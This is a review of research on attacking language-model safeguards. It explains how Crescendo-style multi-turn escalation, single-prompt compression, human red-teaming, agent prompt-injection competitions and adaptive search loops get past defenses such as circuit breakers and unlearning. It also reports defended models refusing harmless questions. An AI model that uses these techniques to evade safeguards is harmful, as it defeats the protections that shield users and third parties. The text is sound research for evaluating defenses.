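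The researchers chose ten harmful objectives that both models refused when asked directly, and ran automated Crescendo 20 times per objective on each model, with at most ten turns and ten backtracks per run. The scoring model classified 64.2% of runs as successful against the original model and 54.2% against the model protected by circuit breakers. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks that the defense had not seen in training. That figure comes from different tests, but the difference is too large to be explained by the choice of objectives alone.

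The average success rate was 54.2%, but rates ranged from 7.1% for one objective to 94.4% for another. A rate of 7.1% is impossible with 20 scored runs, where each success adds 5 percentage points, so some runs probably went unscored. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the scoring model's results did not always match their definition of success, so they carried out five successful attacks by hand for the detailed analysis.

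The researchers trained a probe, a small neural network that classifies the representation of one token as coming from a harmful or a harmless exchange. All the training examples were single-turn, and the probe was right more than 99% of the time on similar examples held back from training. The researchers then took the final, harmful reply from each Crescendo conversation and varied only how much of the conversation came before it.

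The probe classified fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful when more of the conversation was in context. The largest drop usually came when the researchers added the first earlier turn. The share rose again when they replaced the whole conversation with a direct statement of the objective. The model protected by circuit breakers showed the same pattern. This may explain why circuit breakers worked much less well here, since their training covered harmful text that follows a direct request.

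Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that Crescendo may work because none of its messages is explicitly harmful, so the model's representations stay close to those of harmless exchanges and trigger neither refusal nor the circuit breaker. The experiments show that the representations change with the conversation, but not that this change makes the model comply. The probe may also be detecting some other difference between short and long exchanges. The analysis covers five successful attacks on two versions of one small model, with no failed attacks for comparison.

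Two further tests examined how the model's own replies contribute to the attack. In the first, the researchers pasted the entire conversation into a single user message, so that nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's own. The probe's results hardly changed, and the attack generally still worked. In the second, they blocked the influence of the earlier replies on the final one while leaving the user's messages in place. The share of tokens classified as harmful rose clearly in some conversations and very little in others. The model's earlier replies therefore help the attack in some cases, but much of the effect seems to come from the user's choice of words.

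Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues got a different result about the format. Their attack invents a whole dialogue, including the model's supposed replies, and submits it all at once. Formatted as a dialogue, the material reached a harm score of at least 4 on an average of 97.5% of behaviors across four open models. The average was 73.5% when the same material was in a single user message. The gap was much wider for the maximum score, which the dialogue reached on 90% of behaviors and the single message on 29%. However, their program had searched for material that worked as a dialogue, which gave that format an advantage. In both studies, most of the effect can survive without a real exchange of messages, so the content of the context matters a great deal. It is still unsettled whether it also matters who appears to have written that content.

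Other explanations are conjecture so far. Russinovich and colleagues compare Crescendo to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. They did not test for a similar effect in language models, and a model can continue a pattern in its context without any commitment to its earlier answers. They also suggest that models give extra weight to recent text and to text they produced themselves. The masking experiment only partly supports this.

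### Other ways to escalate

Several later attacks keep the gradual approach but change how the attacker plans it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues ran three of them alongside Crescendo on GPT-4o, each with its original settings. Crescendo succeeded on 64.8% of the behaviors under their strictest scoring, which required three judges to agree.

**Foot-in-the-Door** is named after the psychological effect. It uses a series of increasingly harmful requests planned before the conversation starts, whereas Crescendo bases each message on the target's last reply. When the target refuses a request, Foot-in-the-Door inserts an intermediate one to make the step smaller. It succeeded on 17.6% of behaviors when all three judges had to agree, compared with 86.8% according to its own judge.

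ActorBreaker plans its questions in advance and starts each line of questioning from a different "actor", a figure that frames the conversation. If one line fails, the attack can switch to another actor. Its success rate was 43.4%.

**X-Teaming** divides the work among several models, which plan the attack, carry it out and improve it. They prepare a range of strategies beforehand but write the messages during the conversation, as Crescendo does. When a message scores poorly they revise it, and when a strategy fails they can start again with a new one. X-Teaming succeeded on 72.6% of behaviors against GPT-4o and 37.7% against GPT-5, about twice Crescendo's 19.0% on GPT-5. Its original settings allow many fresh starts, so some of its lead over Crescendo may come from extra attempts.

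## Whether the conversation or the number of tries does the work

In a ten-turn attack, the attacker sends the target ten messages instead of one and can learn from ten replies. If a judge scores every reply, the attack also has ten chances to count as a success. Retrying the attack adds more messages, replies and chances. When a multi-turn attack beats a single prompt, the reason may be the context built up in the conversation, the extra queries or the feedback.

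### Conversations against single prompts

Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025), in *AutoAdv*, reported a success rate of 86% on Llama-3.1-8B when their attack could use up to five turns, and 35% when it had only one. An attacker model rewrites a request from AdvBench, reads the target's reply and writes a follow-up if a judge model scores the attempt as a failure. The longer attack could therefore also make more queries, sending up to five messages instead of one.

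Repetition alone could produce a gap almost that large. If every attempt had a 35% chance on every request, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 88% of the time. That is the upper limit for repetition, because the rate falls when some requests are harder than others. Since 86% is so close to the limit, the follow-ups probably did better than fresh copies of the first message would have. But this may be because the attacker could read the replies, rather than because the messages were all in one conversation. A third condition, in which the attacker reads each reply and then starts a new conversation, would have separated the two explanations.

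*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares single-prompt and multi-turn attacks without live feedback. Its 10,389 scripted conversations each have two to six user messages, which stay the same whatever the target replies. A separate program, ADV-LLM, wrote single prompts for the same harmful goals, and each script or prompt got one attempt. The conversations succeeded more often, and their lead grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8%.

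Even with one attempt each, a six-turn script sends six messages while a single prompt sends one. A bigger problem is selection, because MultiBreak contains only conversations that had already succeeded against a set of target models. To get them, the researchers retrained their generators on earlier successes over several rounds and rewrote promising failures. The one-attempt figure leaves out this searching, whereas the single prompts came straight from ADV-LLM. Looking at the five categories with the lowest single-prompt success rates also exaggerates the gain, because some of those rates will be low by chance.

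Repeated attempts also make scripted conversations more likely to succeed. MultiBreak's scripts succeeded 68.2% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B with one attempt and 93.8% with ten, as judged by Llama Guard.

In some comparisons, single prompts do at least as well as conversations. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of attack on three open models and three sets of behaviors, using the same judge. AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated single-turn attack, had an average ASR@1 of 40.9%, compared with 38.4% for X-Teaming and 28.7% for Crescendo, which are both multi-turn attacks. But on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on only 3.8% of the HarmBench behaviors, compared with 10.7% for Crescendo and 36.5% for X-Teaming. Conversation may therefore matter most on models that resist single prompts well. However, the attacks made different numbers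 of calls to the target, so this comparison doesn't settle the question either.

### Taking the conversation away

If the back-and-forth is essential, an attack should fail when all its messages arrive at once. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, tested this with 537 successful attack conversations that human testers had written for Li and colleagues. Their method, M2S ("multi-turn to single-turn"), combines the user's messages from each conversation into one prompt, without the model's replies, using three fixed layouts.

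| Target model | Original conversation | Each layout alone | Best of three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

The success rates the abstract reports for M2S, 70.6% to 95.9%, are those in the last column. Each is based on the best result from three single prompts, while the conversation was run only once, so the extra attempts favor the single prompts. When each layout was compared separately, the single prompt had the higher rate in six of the twelve comparisons and the conversation in the other six.

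These rates count any reply with a StrongREJECT score of at least 0.25 as a success. If only the maximum score of 1 counts, the conversation still did better in ten of the twelve comparisons. On GPT-4o-mini, for example, it scored 1 in 31.7% of cases, compared with 15.6% to 22.9% for the single prompts. The conversation also got past Llama Guard 3 more often, 66.1% of the time compared with 56.6% to 58.5% for the individual layouts.

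Most of these attacks therefore still work without the exchange of messages, although they get a complete answer less often. The conversations may still have been necessary, because human testers found the attacks by talking to a model and reacting to its replies, and M2S reuses those attacks. To show that single prompts are just as good, someone would have to give testers the same amount of time to write them from scratch.

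He and colleagues removed one earlier exchange at a time from successful attacks, kept the attacker's last message, and had the target answer it again. The new reply was no longer harmful in 47.1% of cases. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because the target might have refused on a second try even with the whole conversation in context. On the other hand, if an attack needs at least one of two similar exchanges, removing them one at a time would make both look redundant.

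### Multi-turn attacks under a fixed budget

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues compared five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench behaviors. They split each attack into five modules:

- The evaluation function scores the target's replies.
- The strategy sets the general direction of the conversation.
- Prompt generation writes the messages.
- Refinement rewrites a message that failed.
- Flow control decides whether to continue, retry, start again or stop.

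They ran each attack first with its original settings and up to 50 messages to the target, then with the same limits for every attack: ten messages, three retries per turn and no restarts. In the table, an attack counts as successful only if all three judges agreed that it was, so the standard is the same in every column.

| Attack | GPT-4o, up to 50 messages | GPT-4o, up to 10 | GPT-5, up to 50 messages | GPT-5, up to 10 |
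|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 64.8% | 67.3% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| X-Teaming | 72.6% | 59.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 49.1% | 44.7% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 43.4% | 19.5% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 17.6% | 17.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% |

The smaller message limit changed the ranking. On GPT-4o, X-Teaming led with 50 messages, but Crescendo led with ten. On GPT-5, Crescendo rose from fourth place to second, although its own success rate hardly changed. ActorBreaker, which could no longer switch to a new actor under the common limit, lost more than half of its successes on both models. Part of the apparent advantage of some methods therefore came from having more tries.

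To find out which module mattered most, the researchers replaced Crescendo's modules one at a time with modules from the other attacks. Replacing the prompt generator lowered the success rate substantially, while changes to refinement and flow control had moderate effects. Of the five attacks, only Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after seeing the last reply, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may explain their strength. But the generators also differ in other ways, so the swap does not isolate the effect of reading the replies.

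Another experiment compared two ways to vary repeated runs. Crescendo's generator used the same strategy every time and relied on random sampling for variation, while X-Teaming's used a new strategy for each run. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs and X-Teaming climbed more slowly, but both ended at about the same level. Planning many different strategies in advance therefore added little over repeated sampling.

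All five attacks in *MT-JailBench* use multi-turn conversations, so the results show how much a larger budget helps these attacks, but not whether the same budget would achieve more with single prompts.

### A target that forgets

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separates the attacker's learning from the conversation by giving the target no memory. In each round, an attacker model writes a new input, which the target receives in a fresh session. The attacker has access to its earlier inputs, the target's replies and feedback from the scoring program. The attack runs for up to 15 rounds and stops at the first success.

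The benchmark has 21 scenarios, mostly prompt injections and attempts to extract confidential data, so it covers a different kind of misuse from HarmBench. In one, the target weighs the reviews of a scientific paper and the attacker writes the authors' rebuttal. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target, in 945 battles altogether.

| Target model | Success rate in round 1 | Success rate within 15 rounds |
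|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues give slightly different figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%, in an abstract on the website of the ICML machine-learning conference. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so a longer test would probably have found more failures.

These figures alone don't prove that the attackers learned anything. A constant 1% chance of success per round gives a 14% chance of at least one success in 15 rounds, and a true rate of almost 1% could still produce no successes in 315 first rounds. A control experiment on three scenarios provides better evidence. With 15 attempts per battle in both conditions, attackers that could see the history won 13 of 36 battles, and attackers that could not see it won none, so the history must have made the difference. The history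 included both the target's responses and the attacker's earlier attempts, and the experiment does not show which mattered more.

A replay experiment supports this. Jain and colleagues resent the inputs from 62 successful battles to the same target, each in a fresh session, and the attack succeeded in 67.2% of the replays. If the original successes had been lucky draws with a 1% chance per input, no more than about 14% of the replays should have worked. The same inputs succeeded only 11.8% of the time against the other two target models, so the attackers had mostly found weaknesses specific to the model they attacked.

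The researchers also tested attacks in which the target kept earlier rounds in its context. On three scenarios, this lowered the success rate from 57.4%, with a fresh session each round, to 31.5%. When they rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation, the rate fell further, to 14.8%. In these tasks, a continuing conversation helped the defender, perhaps because having the failed attempts in context made the next one easier to recognize.

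This seems to contradict the results for Crescendo, where earlier turns made the target more willing to comply. But automated Crescendo deletes refused messages, so the context contains mostly cooperative exchanges. Memory may help an attacker who can fill it with such exchanges, and help the defender when it fills with failed attacks. The evidence that it helps the defender comes from only 54 battles per condition.

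### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison of conversations and single prompts would use the same attacker model, behaviors and judge, and allow the same number of messages to the target. The judge would also have to score the same number of replies. Researchers could then vary the attacker's feedback and the target's memory separately, which gives four conditions:

| | Target starts afresh each time | Target remembers the conversation |
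|---|---|---|
| **Attacker does not see replies** | Repeated single prompts | A scripted conversation |
| **Attacker sees replies** | A single prompt revised after each reply | A live conversation |

Comparing the rows would show how much feedback helps, and comparing the columns would show how much conversation helps. Jain and colleagues ran three of the four conditions in their two control experiments, but mainly for prompt injection and on a few scenarios. *AutoAdv* compares a live conversation with a single message, so the feedback, the memory and the number of queries all change at once.

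The number of messages makes a large difference to what counts as a strong attack. Suppose that a conversation of T turns succeeds on some behavior with probability *c*. The same number of independent single prompts does equally well if each succeeds with probability

p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/T)

A ten-turn conversation that works half the time is as effective as ten independent tries of a single prompt that works 6.7% of the time. A single prompt that works 10% of the time looks much weaker than this conversation in a table of ASR@1, but it is the better choice for an attacker who can send ten messages and needs only one of them to work.

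An attack's budget can be measured in units other than messages. Each new message in a conversation makes the model process everything before it again, so ten turns can require more computation than ten separate prompts. An attacker who fears losing an account may care most about the number of refusals or flagged messages. Because *MT-JailBench* found that a different attack performed best with ten messages than with 50, researchers should also report results at several budgets. They should also count the work of preparing an attack, or test it on requests and models that weren't used to develop it. Otherwise, a script that took thousands of trials to find will appear in the results as a single attempt.

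## Human testers against defenses that had reported near-zero failure

In mid-2024, few automated attacks used more than one turn of conversation, so Li and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, hired people to carry out multi-turn attacks. They left out Crescendo, one of the few automated attacks of this kind, because its code was not yet public. Their study was the first to compare in detail experienced human testers with the automated attacks that developers were using to show that their defenses worked.

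### The design

The researchers used the 240 behaviors in HarmBench's test set that don't involve copyrighted text. They tested four defenses, all applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

- RR is the open version of circuit breakers, the defense that Bullwinkel and colleagues later tested.
- LAT (latent adversarial training) trains the model to behave safely even when its internal representations are disturbed.
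- DERTA trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer.
- CYGNET is a closed product from the security company Gray Swan AI that also uses circuit breakers.

They chose no defense that its makers had trained against one particular attack, and they added no separate filters.

The testers used a chat window and could not see the model's internals or probabilities, edit its replies or write the start of a reply for it. They could choose between three temperatures and send as many messages as they had time for. Their comments show that they could also return to an earlier point in a conversation and continue differently. At least six testers worked on each defense, and most of the testers had tested at least three leading language models before release.

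Each behavior went through the following steps:

1. One tester had up to 30 minutes and rated the result as failed, partially successful or fully successful.
2. If the result was only partially successful, a second tester started from scratch without seeing the first one's work.
3. A reviewer checked each full success against HarmBench's criteria. If the reviewer rejected it, a third tester started again, and a second reviewer checked that attempt.
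4. GPT-4o judged the conversations that the reviewers had accepted and could still reject them.

The human success rate is therefore the share of behaviors on which at least one of up to three people succeeded. One person with half an hour would succeed on somewhat fewer behaviors.

For comparison, the researchers ran six automated single-turn attacks with HarmBench's default settings. Two of them, GCG and AutoPrompt, use the model's gradients (calculations that show how a change to the input would affect the output), which the human testers did not have. The researchers also calculated a combined rate, the share of behaviors on which at least one of the six attacks succeeded.

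### The results

| Defense | Human testers | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack | Mean time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' figure) | 0% (developers' figure) | 16.5 minutes |

On the three open defenses, the human testers beat the combined automated attacks by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. The gap was smallest on DERTA, which was already failing against the automated attacks. A developer who relied on the automated attacks would have concluded that RR and LAT were safe on at least 90% of the behaviors.

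Automated results did not predict the ranking under human attack either. CYGNET had done better than RR against automated attacks, but human testers succeeded more often against CYGNET than against RR. The average time per success is also a poor measure of strength, since RR had the lowest success rate but the second-shortest time. These averages exclude failed attempts, and the 30-minute limit caps them.

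The testers' written comments suggest that some of the resistance made the models less useful to ordinary users. RR could produce gibberish in response to common medical words, and LAT sometimes refused harmless questions once it had refused a harmful one. One tester found all the models so cautious that they would not want to use them. Testers also described changing their approach between defenses, because a method that had worked well on CYGNET was nearly useless on LAT.

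### Checks on the comparison

Differences in judging could have inflated the gap, so Li and colleagues made the standard stricter for human attacks. A human attack counted as a success only if the tester, a reviewer and GPT-4o all agreed. GPT-4o rejected between 5.7% and 11.6% of the conversations that reviewers had accepted, depending on the defense. For automated attacks, GPT-4o flagged possible successes and one reviewer then checked them. The reviewers also read 100 randomly chosen replies that GPT-4o had not flagged and found no successes.

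The published automated rates may be too high. On the three open defenses, they correspond to 464 successes in total, the same number of replies that GPT-4o had flagged before the reviewers read them. GPT-4o often accepted partial or irrelevant answers, so if the table still counts replies that the reviewers rejected, the true gap is larger.

The researchers took CYGNET's 0% under automated attack from its developers' paper rather than running the attacks themselves. That paper used the same behaviors but possibly a different system prompt. The testers used CYGNET's API between July 27 and August 7, 2024. CYGNET's own chat site ends the conversation when the circuit breaker detects harmful content, but testers could continue through the API. The 70.4% counts only the 169 behaviors on which testers succeeded before the circuit breaker reacted. Including another 17 successes that came afterwards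 would raise the rate to 77.5%.

### Skill, turns and extra tries

Unlike the automated attacks, the testers had experience, could use several turns, and could keep trying for half an hour. The study did not vary these factors separately. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human testing is superior. Human testing cost orders of magnitude more, and they note that a comparison at equal cost might give different results.

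Of the successful HarmBench attacks, 91.62% took more than one turn. Averaged over the four defenses, testers succeeded on about 71% of behaviors, but counting only single-turn successes would lower that to about 6%, close to the success rate of the best automated attack on RR and LAT. These figures don't show that the attacks needed several turns, because nobody asked the testers to use only one message, and most of the conversations still worked on other models after Ha and colleagues compressed them into single prompts.

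Human skill may not have been essential either. Automated Crescendo beat circuit breakers in 54.2% of runs, close to the 51.7% of behaviors on which the human testers beat RR. The two studies used different goals and judges, but a program that could hold a conversation and retry succeeded about as often as experienced people. The human results still show that the near-zero failure rates did not hold against a realistic attacker.

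Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 user messages, as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks. Each entry records the tester's main tactic, the time taken, the temperature and a note on the tester's reasoning. The dataset leaves out the models' replies and many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, partly because of American export controls. The success rates in the table imply about 685 successes on HarmBench alone, so the published sample is incomplete, and the omissions tilt it toward less dangerous subjects.

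### When the model is supposed to have forgotten

Most defenses try to stop a model from revealing dangerous knowledge, while unlearning tries to remove that knowledge from the model. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) does this by pushing the model's internal representations of a hazardous subject toward random values.

Li and colleagues applied RMU to the same Llama model and tested it on 43 questions from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that people could misuse. They made the questions open-ended. The testers had no technical training in biosecurity and struggled to get answers within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit and let them choose their questions. The experiment ended after 240 hours of work, an average of more than five hours per question. The researchers graded the answers by hand.

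The testers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, a difference of 11 questions, and 39.6 points higher than that of the best single attack. The testers still succeeded less often than they did against any of the four HarmBench defenses. The automated attacks kept their default settings, so the gap between them and the testers also reflects a large difference in effort. Even so, the result shows that much of the supposedly removed knowledge remained in the model.

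*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) tested RMU and four other unlearning methods with stronger automated attacks, including Crescendo and an improved version of GCG. The researchers kept the multiple-choice format, in which guessing gets about 25% of answers right. They also wrote 100 safe questions on closely related biology to see what else the model had lost. The table shows the share of questions Llama-3-8B answered correctly. The third column gives the result under whichever attack worked best.

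| Unlearning method | Hazardous questions, asked directly | Hazardous questions, under attack | Safe questions on related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | not applicable | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 26% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 36% |
| simNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 38% |

When the researchers asked the questions directly, RMU and simNPO looked almost equally good. Under attack, the model treated with simNPO recovered most of its original accuracy, while the one treated with RMU stayed close to guessing. But RMU had also reduced the model to guessing on safe biology questions, and a model that can't answer any biology questions will resist every attempt to extract biological knowledge. The RMU model's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 60.1% to 40.2%.

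These results do not overturn those from human testers. Li and colleagues had chosen RMU settings that preserved the model's general knowledge, so their version was probably less drastic, and Diamant and colleagues used no human testers. On a second model, Zephyr-7B, RMU did much less damage to general knowledge, and the attacks raised accuracy on the hazardous questions from 31.7% to 36.4%. A language model wrote the safe questions, and no expert checked the ones on biology, so the size of the side effect is less certain than its direction.

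### Public competitions

Three people with half an hour each can try far fewer attacks than all the people who might target a popular model. Public competitions come closer to that scale. Gray Swan AI runs the largest, with support from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Nasr and colleagues also used a human competition when they retested twelve published defenses.

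The targets in the Gray Swan competitions are agents, which are models that can use tools such as e-mail, databases or a web browser. Each scenario gives the agent an ordinary job and the participant a harmful goal, such as getting an agent acting as a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition held in March and April 2025, in which participants could address the agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up competition in late 2025 that allowed only planted instructions.

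| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | about 3.2% |

In the spring competition, every model failed at least once on every behavior. Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7%, which is higher than the 3.4% in the table because it is measured per user session, and a session could contain many attempts. Attacks through planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, and attacks through direct messages succeeded in 5.7%.

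The later competition set a harder task, because in most scenarios the agent also had to hide the harmful action from its user. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded in every scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, and in 35% of scenarios against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest share of any model tested.

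Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, and the organizers had asked developers to switch off their separate filters. Most of the models also ran without the extra reasoning step that some offer. But a more skilled or patient attacker could exceed these rates, so they aren't a strict upper bound. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan has held further rounds up to August 2026 and set up a three-week bounty contest against agents in their deployed form.

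### Attacks that carry over to other models

Both teams took successful attacks from one model and tried them on others. Zou and colleagues tested 19 models with 4,700 selected attacks. A single attack per behavior succeeded 20% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, and ten attacks per behavior raised the success rate to nearly 100% for most models. This held even for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. All these attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the figures apply to an attacker who has a collection of proven attacks, not to one starting from scratch.

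Attacks that had beaten the most resistant models transferred best to other models. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models in the later competition. The selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness to get past strong safety training. Alternatively, the best participants may have written most of the 44 attacks, and their attacks would have transferred well whichever model they had first beaten. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to another during the competition, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are.

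An attack that succeeds once does not always succeed again, even on the same model. When the researchers reran the selected attacks on the Claude and GPT models where those attacks had succeeded, at least half worked again. The researchers reran each attack only once per model, so some of the failures may be due to chance.

### A crowd's success and one attacker's

A competition's headline result usually pools everyone's work. If participant *i* has a probability qᵢ of succeeding on a behavior, and the *m* participants work independently, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

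1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₘ)

If 100 participants each have a 3% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one succeeds 95% of the time. The formula is the same as for repeated attempts, with the number of people replacing the number of tries. A crowd can therefore break every scenario even when any one person has a low chance of success.

As with repeated attempts, the real gain is smaller than equal odds would predict, because some scenarios are harder than others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 320 for each of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, about 80% of the scenarios would have had at least one success. Only 35% did, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of scenarios.

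Participants also differ in skill and effort. In the later competition, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues also found a group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one person, that covered 21 scenarios and nine models. A crowd is valuable partly because it is likely to include someone who can find an attack that works this broadly.

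The pooled result is more relevant when someone can publish a working attack for others to copy, especially if attacks carry over between models. For a lone fraudster with limited time, the better guide is one person's success rate within a fixed period, which Li and colleagues came much closer to measuring.

OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to write prompt injections by having it attack other models that were learning to resist it. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested the model against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the late-2025 competition. It succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

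The 13% is almost certainly an average success rate, not the crowd's pooled result. Wallace and colleagues describe their measure as an average, and participants together had broken at least 35% of the available scenarios on every model in the competition. GPT-Red could also test its attack on the target and revise it before submitting it. The older GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without such tests and considerably better with them. GPT-Red was far better than the average human entry, but the comparison doesn't show that it would beat the whole crowd. The researchers note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

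OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The new model withstood all the human attacks in the competition's dataset (one apparent success was a grading error). GPT-Red, which could write new attacks for the same scenarios, still succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts.

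## How an attack is adapted to a defense

The human testers changed their approach from one defense to the next, and GPT-Red revised its attacks after trying them on the target. Researchers studying image classifiers had already found that testing without such adjustments can make a weak defense look strong.

### Lessons from image classifiers

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that a classifier mislabels it. The standard way to make one uses the gradient of the classifier's error. The attacker shifts the pixels in the direction that increases the error, trims the change to a fixed limit, and repeats.

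By 2018, many new defenses seemed to withstand this attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. They made the gradient useless to the attacker, but pictures that fooled the classifier still existed. Some processed the picture with steps that have no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some ran so many rounds of computation that the gradient became too small or too large to use.

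Athalye and colleagues got around each of these obstacles by substituting a smooth approximation for the step without a gradient, averaging the gradient over many random draws, or restating the problem in different variables. Six of the seven defenses failed completely and one failed partly. One of the six randomly resized each picture and padded its edges. Its developers had reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tested and had dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". When Athalye and colleagues attacked it by averaging over the random choices, its accuracy fell to 0%.

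The other two defenses trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and their developers' claims held up. Those claims were modest, since the better of the two classified only 47% of pictures correctly under attack.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One is that an attack that ignores the gradient does better than one that uses it. They cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list can't support that conclusion.

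By 2020, the developers of nearly all new defenses were testing them with adaptive attacks, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defenses they studied to well below what the developers had claimed. Developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without working out what to change for the new one. The attacks that succeeded used only well-known techniques and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so we can't use the result to estimate what share of all defenses would fail, but it does show that a developer can try an adaptive attack in good faith and still miss the weakness.

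### An attacker who knows the design

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Computer security has adopted this principle, and Athalye and colleagues built it into their definition of an adaptive attack. The attacker starts after the developers have fully specified the defense, uses everything known about it, and is limited only by the threat model. If the developers change the defense, they need a new attack to test it.

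This definition is narrower than the usual one for language models. Crescendo is adaptive in that it responds to the target's replies, but it follows the same procedure against every defense. An attack can adapt to the defense's design, the target's replies, or both.

An attacker can know a defense's design without knowing every secret. For defenses that use randomness, Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know the probabilities but not the outcome of each draw. Similarly, everyone may know how a login page works as long as the password stays secret. A leaked password is also easier to replace than a leaked design, which may take months.

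### The search loop

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks on language models as a loop with four steps:

1. **Propose:** produce one or more candidate inputs.
2. **Score:** try them on the defended system and rate how close each came to the goal.
3. **Select:** keep the most promising ones.
4. **Update:** use the results to change how the next candidates are produced, and start again.

The attacker searches for an input *x* that the judge accepts, so that J(x) = 1. While every candidate fails, J is always 0 and can't guide the search, so the attacker needs a finer score that rises as candidates get closer to success. Choosing this score is a large part of adapting an attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that many developers had used a score that tracked success poorly, so even an input with the highest possible score might not have fooled the classifier.

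Nasr and colleagues used four versions of the loop. The first, gradient search, comes from attacks on image classifiers, and GCG is its best-known example for language models. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. The original version repeats this 500 times with 512 candidates each time, for a total of 256,000 trials to optimize a 20-token string. The gradient is often a poor guide, because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect on the model. Nasr and colleagues used gradient search on only one of the twelve defenses they tested, and they generally recommend the other three methods.

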